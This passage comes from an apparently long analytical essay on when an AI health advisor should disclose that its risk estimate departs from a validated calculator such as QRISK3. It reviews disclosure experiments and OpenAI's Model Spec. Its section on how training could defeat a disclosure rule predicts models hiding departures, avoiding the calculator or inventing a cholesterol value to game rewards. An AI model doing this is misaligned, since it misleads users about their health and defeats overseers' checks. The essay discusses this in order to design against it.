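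Telling people what a tool already takes into account may be a more useful kind of explanation. *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* describes experiments in which people predicted product demand and had both an algorithm's predictions and information that the algorithm lacked. People tended to give the algorithm about the same weight every time, so they relied on it too much when their own information was valuable and too little when it wasn't. This increased their prediction errors by 20% to 61%. In a second experiment, telling people which facts the algorithm used reduced the error by 25%, because they became better at judging when to depart from it.

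This is the best evidence here that a disclosure can improve judgment rather than only raise or lower trust. However, the participants were deciding on their own departures, not judging an AI's. A user who learns that QRISK3 already includes family history may become better at rejecting an adjustment that counts it twice, but no participant had to evaluate such an explanation from an advisor that had made the mistake itself.

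### When disclosure backfires

Much of the research on disclosure concerns advisors with a conflict of interest, such as a doctor who earns money from a treatment. Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2013), in *The Burden of Disclosure*, found that disclosing a conflict can make people follow advice they trust less. In their first experiment, 120 pairs of strangers in Pittsburgh played advisor and chooser. The chooser picked one of two lotteries, A or B. In an earlier test, 98% of people had preferred the prizes in A. Some advisors would get a prize of their own only if the chooser picked B.

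The share of choosers who picked B rose from 42% when these advisors kept quiet about their incentive to 76% when they disclosed it. Advisors who disclosed also recommended B somewhat more often, but that doesn't explain the increase, because the share rose from 53% to 81% even among choosers whose advisor recommended B. These choosers could see both lists of prizes, so they weren't relying on the advisor's knowledge. They trusted the advice less after the disclosure, but they felt more pressure to help the advisor and more uncomfortable about refusing, because they had heard the disclosure as a request for a favor.

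Sah and colleagues identified four ways to reduce this pressure: someone other than the advisor makes the disclosure, the advisor doesn't know that the chooser has been told, the chooser can change their mind later, or the chooser decides in private. Refusing advice after a disclosure can also look like an accusation. *Insinuation Anxiety* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2018) reports four further experiments, three of them with medical scenarios, in which people worried about signaling distrust this way.

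Disclosure can also raise trust when it shouldn't. In *Conflict of interest disclosure as an expertise cue*, Sah, Malaviya and Thompson (2018) found that readers could take a blogger's disclosure of a conflict of interest as a sign of expertise and find the blogger more persuasive. The effect weakened when readers thought carefully about the disclosure.

Advisors may change their behavior too. Sah and Loewenstein cite earlier research in which advisors with an unavoidable conflict of interest felt entitled to give more biased advice once it was disclosed, as if the listener had been fairly warned. But in their own three experiments, the prospect of disclosure led advisors to turn down conflicts they could avoid, so that they would have nothing to declare.

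### Why a conflict of interest is an imperfect parallel

A listener who is told of a conflict of interest learns that the advisor's motives may have biased the advice, but not by how much or what unbiased advice would be. An advisor who discloses a departure can include the baseline figure, so the user can compare that 6% with the advisor's 15%. The advisor may also be right to depart from the baseline, whereas almost everyone in the lottery experiment agreed that B was worse.

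The pressure to comply probably matters much less for an AI advisor. A chatbot doesn't win a prize if the user accepts its 15%. The user also normally decides in private and can reconsider the next day, which are two of the conditions under which the pressure fell. Some users may still feel awkward about contradicting a friendly chatbot, but the experiments with human advisors can't show how common that is.

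The expertise effect seems more likely to carry over. An advisor that says it considered QRISK3 and went beyond it may sound more thorough than one that never mentions a calculator. A user who reads the disclosure quickly could therefore give the 15% more weight.

Disclosure might make the developer of an AI advisor, rather than the advisor itself, feel licensed. The developer could decide that flagging departures is enough and leave an inaccurate advisor uncorrected. Or it could train the advisor to depart less often, as the human advisors avoided conflicts. That would help if most departures were bad, but the advisor might also stop departing in broken-leg cases, where the user most needs it to.

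### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

Two findings about how people treat algorithms are relevant when a calculator's number appears beside an AI's. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to discount an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even if it is still more accurate than the human alternative. Algorithm appreciation is the tendency of laypeople to give advice more weight when they think it comes from an algorithm than from a person. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found appreciation in experiments where people estimated quantities from a picture and predicted which songs would be popular. Researchers they asked to forecast the result expected the opposite.

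The findings are compatible, because algorithm aversion appears after people see an algorithm make mistakes, while algorithm appreciation can exist before they have seen any. But both findings come from comparing an algorithm with a person, and in the heart case both numbers come from machines. The theory doesn't predict which number users would prefer. Appreciation would lead them to prefer the calculator's if they thought of the chatbot as something like a person, and might lead them to prefer the chatbot's if they saw it as the more advanced machine.

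Aversion depends on seeing errors, but a ten-year heart risk takes ten years to check. A track-record statement would tell users about errors they can't observe. If it covered only the advisor's errors or only the calculator's, it might push users toward the other more than the evidence justifies. *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, by Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla, reviews research showing that people penalize algorithms more than humans for imperfection, so even a good but imperfect record might put some users off.

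People accept an algorithm more readily if they can adjust its answer. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst et al., 2018) found that this was true even when people could change the forecasts only slightly, and that it made their forecasts more accurate. A user who would reject an estimate of 6% might therefore accept it as a starting point. It is less clear whether this would hold if the AI made the adjustment.

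Experts with plenty of other information may hardly react to a number. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, randomly varied which of two similarly accurate scores admissions officers saw on 19,545 applications to a selective American university. The two models placed more than 70% of applicants in different tenths of the ranking, but showing officers the more favorable score didn't meaningfully raise an applicant's chance of admission. The officers also had essays, grades and recommendation letters, whereas a user who asks a chatbot about their heart may have only the chatbot's answer.

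### Seeing both numbers

We found no experiment that showed people a validated calculator's answer beside an AI's different answer, and none that told them how accurate such departures usually are. *Factors influencing the use of a decision rule in a probabilistic task* (Arkes, Dawes and Christensen, 1986), an early study of when people use a formula, may have come close.

The closest study we found used a forecasting game. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026), 69 participants on a university course played a city manager who predicts things such as the number of applications for a grant. They made a forecast, saw advice and then revised their forecast. In some rounds they saw two recommendations, one labeled as coming from the city's own AI system and the other from a personal AI assistant. On average, their final forecasts gave a weight of 0.35 to their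 first forecast, 0.37 to the city's system and 0.28 to the personal assistant.

If people treated a calculator like the city's system and a chatbot like the personal assistant, a user who first guessed 10% and then saw 6% from the calculator and 15% from the chatbot would settle on about 9.9%. If we leave out the user's own guess, the user would move about 43% of the way from the calculator's answer to the chatbot's (0.28 divided by 0.65). By the departure slope formula, moving that far improves on the calculator's answer if the slope is above about 0.22. The Bridgewater system's slope on heavily traded markets was about a third, which is high enough to justify this partial move but too low to justify adopting the system's answer outright.

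Showing both numbers could therefore help even if users can't tell good departures from bad ones, because they split the difference. This argument for giving the baseline's number is tentative, but it is better than any that the experiments on warnings provide. It rests on a small sample, invented forecasts and sources that nobody described as validated. Splitting the difference would hurt if the slope were close to zero, as it was for the four models in *ForecastGym*, or if the user had a broken-leg reason to accept the 15% in full.

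A flag would be less useful to users without a number. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) suggests that people who receive only verbal advice from an opaque algorithm, such as that a person in a photo is more likely to be over 21, may not treat it as evidence of any definite strength. A user told only "My estimate is higher than the calculator's" has a similar problem.

Two conflicting numbers might also make people more willing to admit that they don't know. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked people about obscure details in films and let them decline to answer. In one of the five experiments, people declined 35% of the time without AI advice, but only 1% of the time when an AI's answer appeared automatically, although that answer was usually wrong. Paying for correct answers and charging for errors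 raised this to 7%. A user who sees both 6% and 15% might more readily conclude that they need a doctor, but the researchers never showed people two conflicting answers.

The advisor could instead withhold its own estimate and send the user to the calculator. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) found in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* that when an AI sometimes declined to advise on personal finance, self-described experts became more likely to accept the advice it did give. People who thought they knew little tended to become less likely to accept it, and they may most need advice about a heart-risk score.

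### Whether users can learn the record themselves

Users would not need a track-record statement if they learned from experience when to trust an advisor. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments to test whether users learn this. People answered questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI that argued for an assigned answer. The AI was always right for some people and always wrong for others.

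When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, the AI that was always right went on to persuade them 67% of the time, and the AI that was always wrong 21%. People without this feedback couldn't tell the two apart. The AI that was always wrong persuaded them 48% of the time, compared with 38% for the one that was always right. A user who asks about a ten-year risk also lacks this feedback, so someone else has to provide the AI's track record.

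Using an AI can even make people worse at noticing a departure from the base rate. In a small study, von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, 2025) asked 46 people to decide whether patients had a cold, influenza or dengue fever, with help from an AI. One version of the AI, trained on data with too many dengue cases, made people worse at judging when to rely on it. Its bias and their own neglect of base rates reinforced each other.

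Jones and colleagues cite several earlier experiments in which people relied more on systems described to them as more accurate. This is a reason to expect a track-record statement to have some effect. But those descriptions covered a system's general accuracy, while a track-record statement here would cover only the cases where the advisor and the calculator disagree.

### The missing experiment

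Researchers could test the disclosures directly by randomly assigning people to see one of five versions of the same advice:

1. The advisor's 15% alone.
2. The 15% and a statement that a validated calculator gives a different answer.
3. Both numbers.
4. Both numbers, the advisor's reason, and whether the calculator already takes that reason into account.
5. Both numbers and a true statement of how accurate such departures have been.

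Comparing the third version with the second would show what the baseline's number adds, and comparing the third with the fourth and fifth would show the effects of the reason and the record. The cases should come from medical records with known outcomes. In some, the advisor's number should be closer to the observed rate among similar patients, for instance because the patient has an inherited disorder that the calculator leaves out. In others, the calculator's number should be closer, for instance because the advisor counted family history twice. A few cases with no departure, some of them wrongly flagged, would show how much harm false flags do.

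Participants would give an estimate and decide whether to ask a doctor about treatment, before and after seeing the advice. The main result would be how far their answers moved toward the advice in the good cases and the bad ones. The researchers could also record trust, but they shouldn't substitute it for this measure.

The track-record statement needs a further test in which some participants get advice from a system with a departure slope near zero, others get advice from one with a high slope, and both groups see a true statement of their system's record. If people discount both systems equally, the statement works only as a general warning. If they discount the worse system more, they are using the information in the statement.

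Such a study would have to be larger than most of those described here. If each person judged one case, detecting a fall in the acceptance of bad departures from 50% to 40% would take about 385 people per version, with the usual 80% chance of finding a real effect. Showing that acceptance of bad departures fell by ten points more than acceptance of good ones would take about 770 people for each kind of case in each version. Having each person judge several cases would reduce these numbers. Participants should also return for several sessions, because people may read a disclosure carefully the first time but skip it by the tenth.

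## When a disclosure is owed and what it should say

Until someone runs that experiment, developers have to choose a disclosure rule based on incomplete evidence. Even the experiment wouldn't settle everything, because a user might be entitled to hear about the calculator's 6% even if hearing it didn't improve the average user's decision.

### What a confident answer implies

Suppose a friend is looking at a train timetable, and you ask when the last train leaves. The friend answers 9:40. The printed time is 9:25, but your friend has a hunch that the train will be late. If you arrive at 9:35 and the train has gone, you will feel misled, even though your friend gave you an honest opinion. People who are looking at a tested source normally pass on its answer or say that they aren't, so you assumed 9:40 was the printed time.

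An AI advisor that runs QRISK3, gets 6% and tells the user 15% creates the same false impression. A figure as precise as 15% sounds calculated, and the user has no reason to suspect that the advisor has set aside a better-tested figure.

This argument depends on what users expect. If everyone knew that chatbots answer health questions from a general impression, "15%" would imply no more than a stranger's guess would. Developers could try to create that expectation with a standing notice, but general warnings have done little in experiments so far.

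The argument for disclosure is also weaker when the advisor never consulted a calculator, because it had no result to override. Such an advisor misleads the user less than one that silently contradicts a result, but it should still admit that it didn't check. If it can run a calculator in seconds, it should either do so or tell the user that it hasn't. This matters because most undisclosed departures from the baseline probably happen when the advisor never consults a tool.

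### What the user can do with the baseline

A second argument for disclosure is that the user decides whether to take a statin, and they can't decide properly without knowing the 6% figure. This argument doesn't depend on what users expect.

Suppose the advisor estimated 15%, higher than QRISK3's figure, because the user gave up smoking three months ago. QRISK3 has one category for all ex-smokers, including those who quit 20 years ago, so it may underestimate the risk of someone who has just stopped. A user who hears both numbers and the reason can reply that they only ever smoked at parties. They can also run QRISK3 again as a light smoker. If that gives 8%, smoking can't justify the 15%, because having just quit is hardly worse than still smoking. A user who hears only "15%" doesn't know that smoking raised the estimate, so they can't correct or test that reason.

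One objection to disclosure is that the AI may be the better predictor, so mentioning the 6% would move the user's estimate away from the truth. How much harm this does depends on how accurate the AI is when it departs from the baseline and on how people combine two numbers. In the forecasting game with two advisors, the weights people gave each source implied that they moved about 43% of the way from the first to the second. A user in the heart case who did the same would end up at about 10%. The table shows how far that estimate would be from the rate of heart attacks and strokes among similar users.

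| Departure slope | Actual rate | Error if the user hears only 15% | Error if the user hears both numbers | Error if the user hears only 6% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6% | 9 points | 4 points | 0 points |
| 1/3 | 9% | 6 points | 1 point | 3 points |
| 0.8 | 13% | 2 points | 3 points | 7 points |

Compared with silence, disclosure makes the user's belief about one point less accurate if the advisor is very good and about five points more accurate if the advisor is poor. A developer that doesn't know how good its advisor is should show both the advisor's number and the baseline's. The 43% comes from one small study with invented forecasts, so the exact errors are only illustrative, but any user who settles on a number between the advisor's and the baseline's gets some protection from a poor advisor.

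Now suppose the developer has tested the advisor on new patients and found that it clearly beats QRISK3. The advisor then has known error rates for a stated population, so it is also a validated tool, and its 15% is a second baseline. It should still tell the user that two tested tools give different estimates and which tool has done better, because the user's doctor will probably run QRISK3, get 6% and dismiss the 15% unless the user can explain where it came from.

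Without such a test, we don't know whether the AI is better than the calculator. Some models may well be, and last year's results may understate what this year's model can do. That is a good reason to test each new version, but it doesn't justify hiding the calculator's answer in the meantime.

### Who should see the record

A third argument for disclosure is that researchers can score recorded departures, as they did with the federal probation officers' overrides. Strictly, this only supports recording both answers, because a developer could log the 6% and the 15% without ever mentioning the 6% to the user.

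Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Transparency as a Principal-Agent Problem*, argue that different audiences need different information, so disclosure shouldn't be a yes-or-no choice. For example, a company might publish its algorithm's error rates but show the code only to regulators. On this approach, the user in the heart case would get the 6% and the reason for departing from it. An auditor would get the logged pairs of answers, with names removed, and the public would get the departure slope and the number of cases behind it.

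Cofone and Strandburg write about algorithms that make decisions about people, such as loan applicants and job candidates, but their main worry applies to advisors too. They see the organizations that build and use these algorithms as agents of the public that may keep secrets for their own benefit, so they don't think these organizations alone should decide what to disclose. The developer of an AI advisor has a similar conflict of interest. A missed heart attack can lead to a lawsuit and bad publicity, while a needless prescription seldom does, so the developer may be content with an advisor that overestimates risk.

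The article proposes a test that could catch this. If an algorithm's false alarms and misses are badly out of balance, its owner should have to disclose more unless the owner can justify the imbalance. In an advisor's log, the warning sign would be overrides that mostly raise the baseline's estimate when outcomes are no higher than the baseline predicted. The federal officers' overrides had this pattern.

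Disclosing the 6% would reveal nothing about how the advisor works, because the figure comes from somebody else's calculator. A person who wants to know their own risk also gains little by gaming the estimate. Companies' usual arguments for secrecy, that disclosure would expose trade secrets or help people game the system, are therefore weak here.

### When people disagree about the baseline

A duty to report the baseline assumes there is only one. If the base rate for the user's age and sex is 8%, QRISK3 gives 6% and another tool gives 11%, a critic could reasonably ask which number the advisor departed from.

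The 8% is the easiest figure to set aside. QRISK3 uses age and sex along with many other facts, and researchers have tested it on British patients, so it is the better baseline for a British user. The advisor should use the most specific tool that someone has validated for people like the user. If two such tools disagree, the advisor should tell the user both results, because 6% and 11% fall on opposite sides of a 10% decision threshold.

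The more serious danger is that the advisor chooses the baseline after making its estimate. An advisor that has already estimated a probability of 15% could search for a reference class with a rate of 14% and report that it agrees with the baseline. Operators can prevent this by deciding in advance which tool applies to each question, for example by using the calculators NICE recommends for patients in England.

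Sometimes no validated tool fits the user's case, so the advisor has no override to disclose. For example, an advisor that doesn't use QRISK3 for a user with type 1 diabetes isn't overriding it, but should still explain that the calculator doesn't apply, because the user may find it online and wonder why the answers differ.

### Four possible rules

The arguments so far rule out silence when the two estimates are as far apart as 6% and 15%, but they don't settle how often the advisor should disclose an override or in what form. The table compares four rules.

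| Rule | What the user hears in the heart case | Main advantage | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never disclose | "Your risk is about 15%." | Short and clear | The user can't question the departure |
| Disclose every departure | "15%. This differs from a validated calculator." | Easy to state and to audit | The same notice appears when the gap is trivial |
| Disclose material departures | The same notice, but only when the gap matters | Users see fewer notices | Someone has to define "material" |
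| Baseline first, then the adjustment and its reason | "QRISK3 gives 6%. I would go higher, to 15%, because you stopped smoking only recently." | The user can check the reason | Longer, and the advisor must obtain the baseline |

A rule requiring advisors to disclose every departure from the baseline, however small, would work badly. Two separate estimates of a probability rarely match exactly, so nearly every numerical answer would carry a notice. For guidelines, GPT-5 failed to follow 37% of recommendations in the largest test, which suggests that more than a third of answers would carry one. Users would probably learn to skip the notices, as doctors do with drug alerts, and then miss one that flagged a large difference, such as 6% versus 15%.

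The advisor should disclose only material departures from the baseline, which reduces the number of notices. It should give the baseline first, then its own figure and the reason for the difference, and tell the user whether the tool already counts that reason. Putting the baseline first makes the disclosure harder to skip, because the 6% is part of the answer rather than a warning attached to it. The operator can log other departures without notifying the user.

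The advisor can keep the two estimates separate by making its own before it runs the calculator. Its answer can still present the baseline first.

### What makes a departure material

A departure is material if it could change what the user does. The clearest sign of this is that the two answers fall on opposite sides of a threshold for action. If QRISK3 gives 9% and the advisor gives 11%, the gap is only two points, but it crosses the NICE threshold, so the advisor should tell the user.

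The same holds when the advisor lowers the estimate from 11% to 9%. Lowering an estimate may deserve more attention than raising one, because a user who hears 11% will probably discuss treatment with a doctor, who can run the calculator and correct a mistake, while one who hears 9% may never make the appointment.

This test fails when the advisor doesn't know what the user is deciding. The user may live in the United States, where the threshold for recommending treatment is lower, or may be deciding whether to retire early. The advisor therefore needs a second test that doesn't depend on the decision. This test is whether the gap is larger than the tool's known error, meaning how far its predictions have been from the observed rates in groups of people like the user. The error has to be measured across groups because one person either has a heart attack or doesn't.

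Suppose that in outside tests, groups with a predicted risk of 6% had actual rates between 4% and 8%. An advisor that answers 7% is within the calculator's observed error, and no decision depends on the difference, so it can leave out the 6%. An advisor that answers 15% is claiming to know something that the calculator doesn't account for. If QRISK3 gives 20% and the advisor gives 35%, a statin would be recommended either way, but the gap is large enough that the user may want to act sooner or do more.

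The second test shouldn't replace the first. A poor tool has a large known error, so almost any departure from it would count as immaterial, even one that led the user to refuse a treatment. With a very precise tool, a difference of half a point could exceed the known error and trigger a pointless disclosure. Developers could ignore gaps that small unless they cross a threshold. Only the first test makes sense for guidelines, because a recommendation has no error range.

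### The heart case in three versions

In the heart case, the gap between 6% and 15% is material on both tests. What the advisor should tell the user depends on its track record. If nobody has measured it, the disclosure could read:

> The QRISK3 calculator puts your ten-year risk of a heart attack or stroke at 6%. I think it is higher, perhaps 15%, because you stopped smoking only three months ago and the calculator treats all ex-smokers alike. Nobody has tested how accurate I am when I disagree with it. Doctors usually offer a statin at 10% or higher, so it's worth asking yours which figure to use.

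Now suppose the developer has tested the advisor on old medical records and found a departure slope of one third. The best estimate, a blend of the two figures, is then 9%, which is below the 10% threshold that the advisor's own figure crosses:

> QRISK3 puts your ten-year risk of a heart attack or stroke at 6%. I first estimated 15%, because you stopped smoking only three months ago. But among past patients given the same two estimates, about 9 in 100 had a heart attack or stroke, so 9% is my best estimate. That is just below the 10% at which doctors usually offer a statin, though you can still ask about one.

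In this version the advisor has corrected its answer. A developer that knows the slope is one third shouldn't let the advisor recommend 15% with a warning that such figures are often too high, because the user would then have to work out the 9%. The last clause is there because the NICE threshold isn't absolute.

With a good record, say a slope of 0.8, the best estimate is about 13%:

> QRISK3 puts your ten-year risk of a heart attack or stroke at 6%. I first estimated 15%, because you stopped smoking only three months ago. Among past patients with the same pair of estimates, about 13 in 100 had a heart attack or stroke, so the QRISK3 figure is probably too low for you. Doctors usually offer a statin from 10%, so I would ask about one.

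If the advisor instead always had to add that departures from a validated calculator are usually less accurate, the warning would be false in the third version, where this advisor's departures have been more accurate than the calculator. A user who believed it would go back to the 6% estimate, less than half the true risk. Among 1,000 such users, about 130 would have a heart attack or stroke within ten years. If a statin prevented a quarter of these and the warning persuaded half the users not to take one, about 16 people would have a preventable heart attack or stroke.

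The blanket statement that the advisor is less accurate than the calculator can mislead even when it is true. The advisor's figures are less accurate on average whenever the slope is below one half, but the blended estimate reaches 10% at a slope of 4/9 (about 0.44). At a slope of 0.47, the advisor's figures would be less accurate, but the best estimate would still be 10.2%, high enough for a doctor to offer a statin. Lower accuracy is a reason not to replace the calculator's answer with the advisor's, but it is not a reason to ignore the advisor.

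The blanket statement is hardly better when there is no record. It would rest mainly on evidence about probation officers, judges and hiring managers, while the slopes measured for AI forecasters range from about zero to 0.87. Saying "Nobody has tested this" is less informative but true, and may embarrass the developer into running the test.

The test would need many patients. Suppose the developer found 1,000 old records where QRISK3 gave about 6% and the advisor about 15%, and 9% of those patients had an event. The 95% confidence interval would run from roughly 7% to 11%, which includes the threshold. Narrowing it to between 8% and 10% would take about 3,100 records. Showing that the advisor has a good record would take fewer patients. If 13% of the 1,000 patients had an event, the interval would be about 11% to 15%, above the threshold. The developer could also pool departures of every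 size to estimate one slope, but would then have to assume that the same share of each departure is right.

Old records have an advantage over live conversations for testing the advisor's estimates. A user who hears that their heart attack risk is 15% is more likely to take a statin and so less likely to have a heart attack, which would make the estimate look too high. The patients in old records never heard the advisor's estimate, so it can't have changed what happened to them.

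### How training could defeat the rule

Developers would probably train their models to follow a disclosure rule. This training could inadvertently teach a model to repeat the baseline so that it has nothing to disclose, or to depart from it in ways that are hard to detect.

A small penalty for disclosure would be enough to make the advisor repeat the baseline. Suppose a developer rewards the advisor for a good Brier score but deducts a little whenever it mentions a conflict with a calculator, perhaps because users rate such answers lower. If the user's true risk is 15%, answering 15% instead of the calculator's 6% improves the expected Brier score by (0.15 − 0.06)², or 0.0081. A deduction of 0.01 would therefore favor repeating 6%, even if the advisor's own estimate is 15%. If the true risk is 9%, the improvement is only 0.0009, so a much smaller deduction would have the same effect. The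 advisor would then withhold its own estimate in cases, such as a broken leg, where its judgment is most useful.

An advisor can also easily hide a departure from the baseline. It could describe the risk as "somewhat raised" and give no number to compare. If the rule covered only overrides, the advisor could avoid using the calculator. It could also invent a cholesterol level that brings QRISK3's answer close to its own. A model could do any of this without intending to. Training reinforces whatever gets a higher reward, and OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) acknowledges that a model can produce the right outputs in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in new situations.

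These are predictions from incentives, not findings, but they favor having a separate program make the comparison. If that program runs the calculator on facts the user has confirmed, and adds the 6% to the answer when the gap is material, the model gains nothing by avoiding the calculator or inventing a cholesterol level. Developers should penalize a model for misreporting a departure from the baseline, but never for the departure itself. They can test for excessive caution with cases where repeating the baseline is wrong because the calculator leaves out a decisive fact.

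### What OpenAI asks of its models

OpenAI's public Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. Some of its rules are fixed, and others are defaults that users and developers can change. According to OpenAI, only an explicit instruction can override the defaults on truthfulness, while context alone can shift weaker defaults, called guidelines.

The most important default for silent departures is "Do not lie". In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) counts it as misleading to deliberately withhold information that would "materially change the user's understanding of the truth". OpenAI also says models should be forthright about anything a reasonable user might find surprising or consequential. An advisor that has seen QRISK3's 6% and reports only 15% seems to break this rule, since the 6% would change what the user believes about their risk and possibly what they do.

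An example in the document supports this reading. A developer has told the model to use only metric units, and a user asks for the distance to the sun in miles. OpenAI wants the model to say it can't answer in miles, then give the distance in kilometers. Giving kilometers without comment counts as a violation because it misleads the user about the conflict between the developer's instruction and the user's request. Failing to mention a calculator whose risk estimate is less than half the AI's own should count as misleading too.

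But the rule covers only information that the model withholds "deliberately". An advisor that never thought of QRISK3 hasn't withheld QRISK3's answer, so the rule fits overrides much better than other departures. Another example suggests a duty to look for a baseline. A model that is asked for the MD5 hash (a code calculated from text) of an unfamiliar word and can't compute it should recommend a dedicated tool instead of guessing. By the same reasoning, an advisor without access to QRISK3 would send the user to the calculator.

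Under a separate guideline, "Express uncertainty", models should mention uncertainty when doing so "would (or should)" influence the user's behavior, especially when a mistake could cause serious harm. This is close to the definition of a material departure, but it applies to how sure the model is, so an advisor confident in its 15% could follow the guideline without mentioning the 6%.

The guideline could even discourage a track-record statement. By default, OpenAI wants models to express uncertainty with phrases such as "I think" and to avoid percentages unless the user or developer asks for them. The user in the heart case did ask for a probability, so both the 6% and the 15% are appropriate. It is less clear that the model should volunteer that 9 in 100 similar patients had a heart attack or stroke, because that figure partly quantifies the model's own reliability.

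The document's guidance for medical questions is also to give information rather than definitive advice, with a short disclaimer or a suggestion to see a professional. An answer such as "Your risk is about 15%, but please ask a doctor" would arguably follow that guidance without telling the user about the calculator.

OpenAI has changed the Model Spec several times since then. Its *Model Release Notes* list an August 18, 2026 update that added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits," but they don't describe the section further. A duty to be clear about limits could well require an advisor to admit that it hasn't run a calculator. However, another tool's answer isn't a limit of the model, so the duty wouldn't obviously require the advisor to disclose the 6%.

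OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the company reorganized its Model Spec around five values on October 29. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarizes two that are relevant here. The first, honesty and transparency, is that a model should tell the truth about its knowledge, actions and uncertainty. The second, human agency, is that it should help people understand their situation and make their own choices. Human agency is the better argument for disclosure, because a user who sees only the 15% figure has less information to base a choice on.

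In the newsletter post *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes a new passage from the October text warning that a model undermines human agency if it "privately decides" what someone really wants and substitutes its own judgment. The passage is about people's goals rather than their health risks, but an advisor that silently replaces a 6% risk estimate with 15% also makes a private judgment on the user's behalf, and that judgment may determine whether the user gets treatment.

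Under these rules, a user has good grounds to complain if the advisor makes a material override without disclosing it, and weaker grounds if the advisor never consulted the calculator. None of the rules requires a track-record statement. A developer that wanted the fuller disclosure could probably get it by asking, because developers can adjust these defaults.

A written rule also doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, tested OpenAI's models on 596 short conversations covering the text-based parts of the Model Spec. GPT-4o complied in 72% of them, GPT-5 Thinking in 89% and GPT-5.4 Thinking, a newer model, in 87%. Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously, because the test doesn't weight the rules by importance or by how often they come up. GPT-5 Thinking also graded the responses, which may have raised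 its own score, although the researchers checked the grading criteria against human judgments.

The scores cover every kind of rule, so they don't measure how often a model reports a calculator's answer that it has overridden. The same method could measure this. Each test conversation comes with a short description of what counts as compliance, and some include the output of a tool. A researcher could write a conversation in which QRISK3 returns 6% and the patient's notes could lead the model to estimate a higher risk, then count an answer as compliant only if it includes the 6%.
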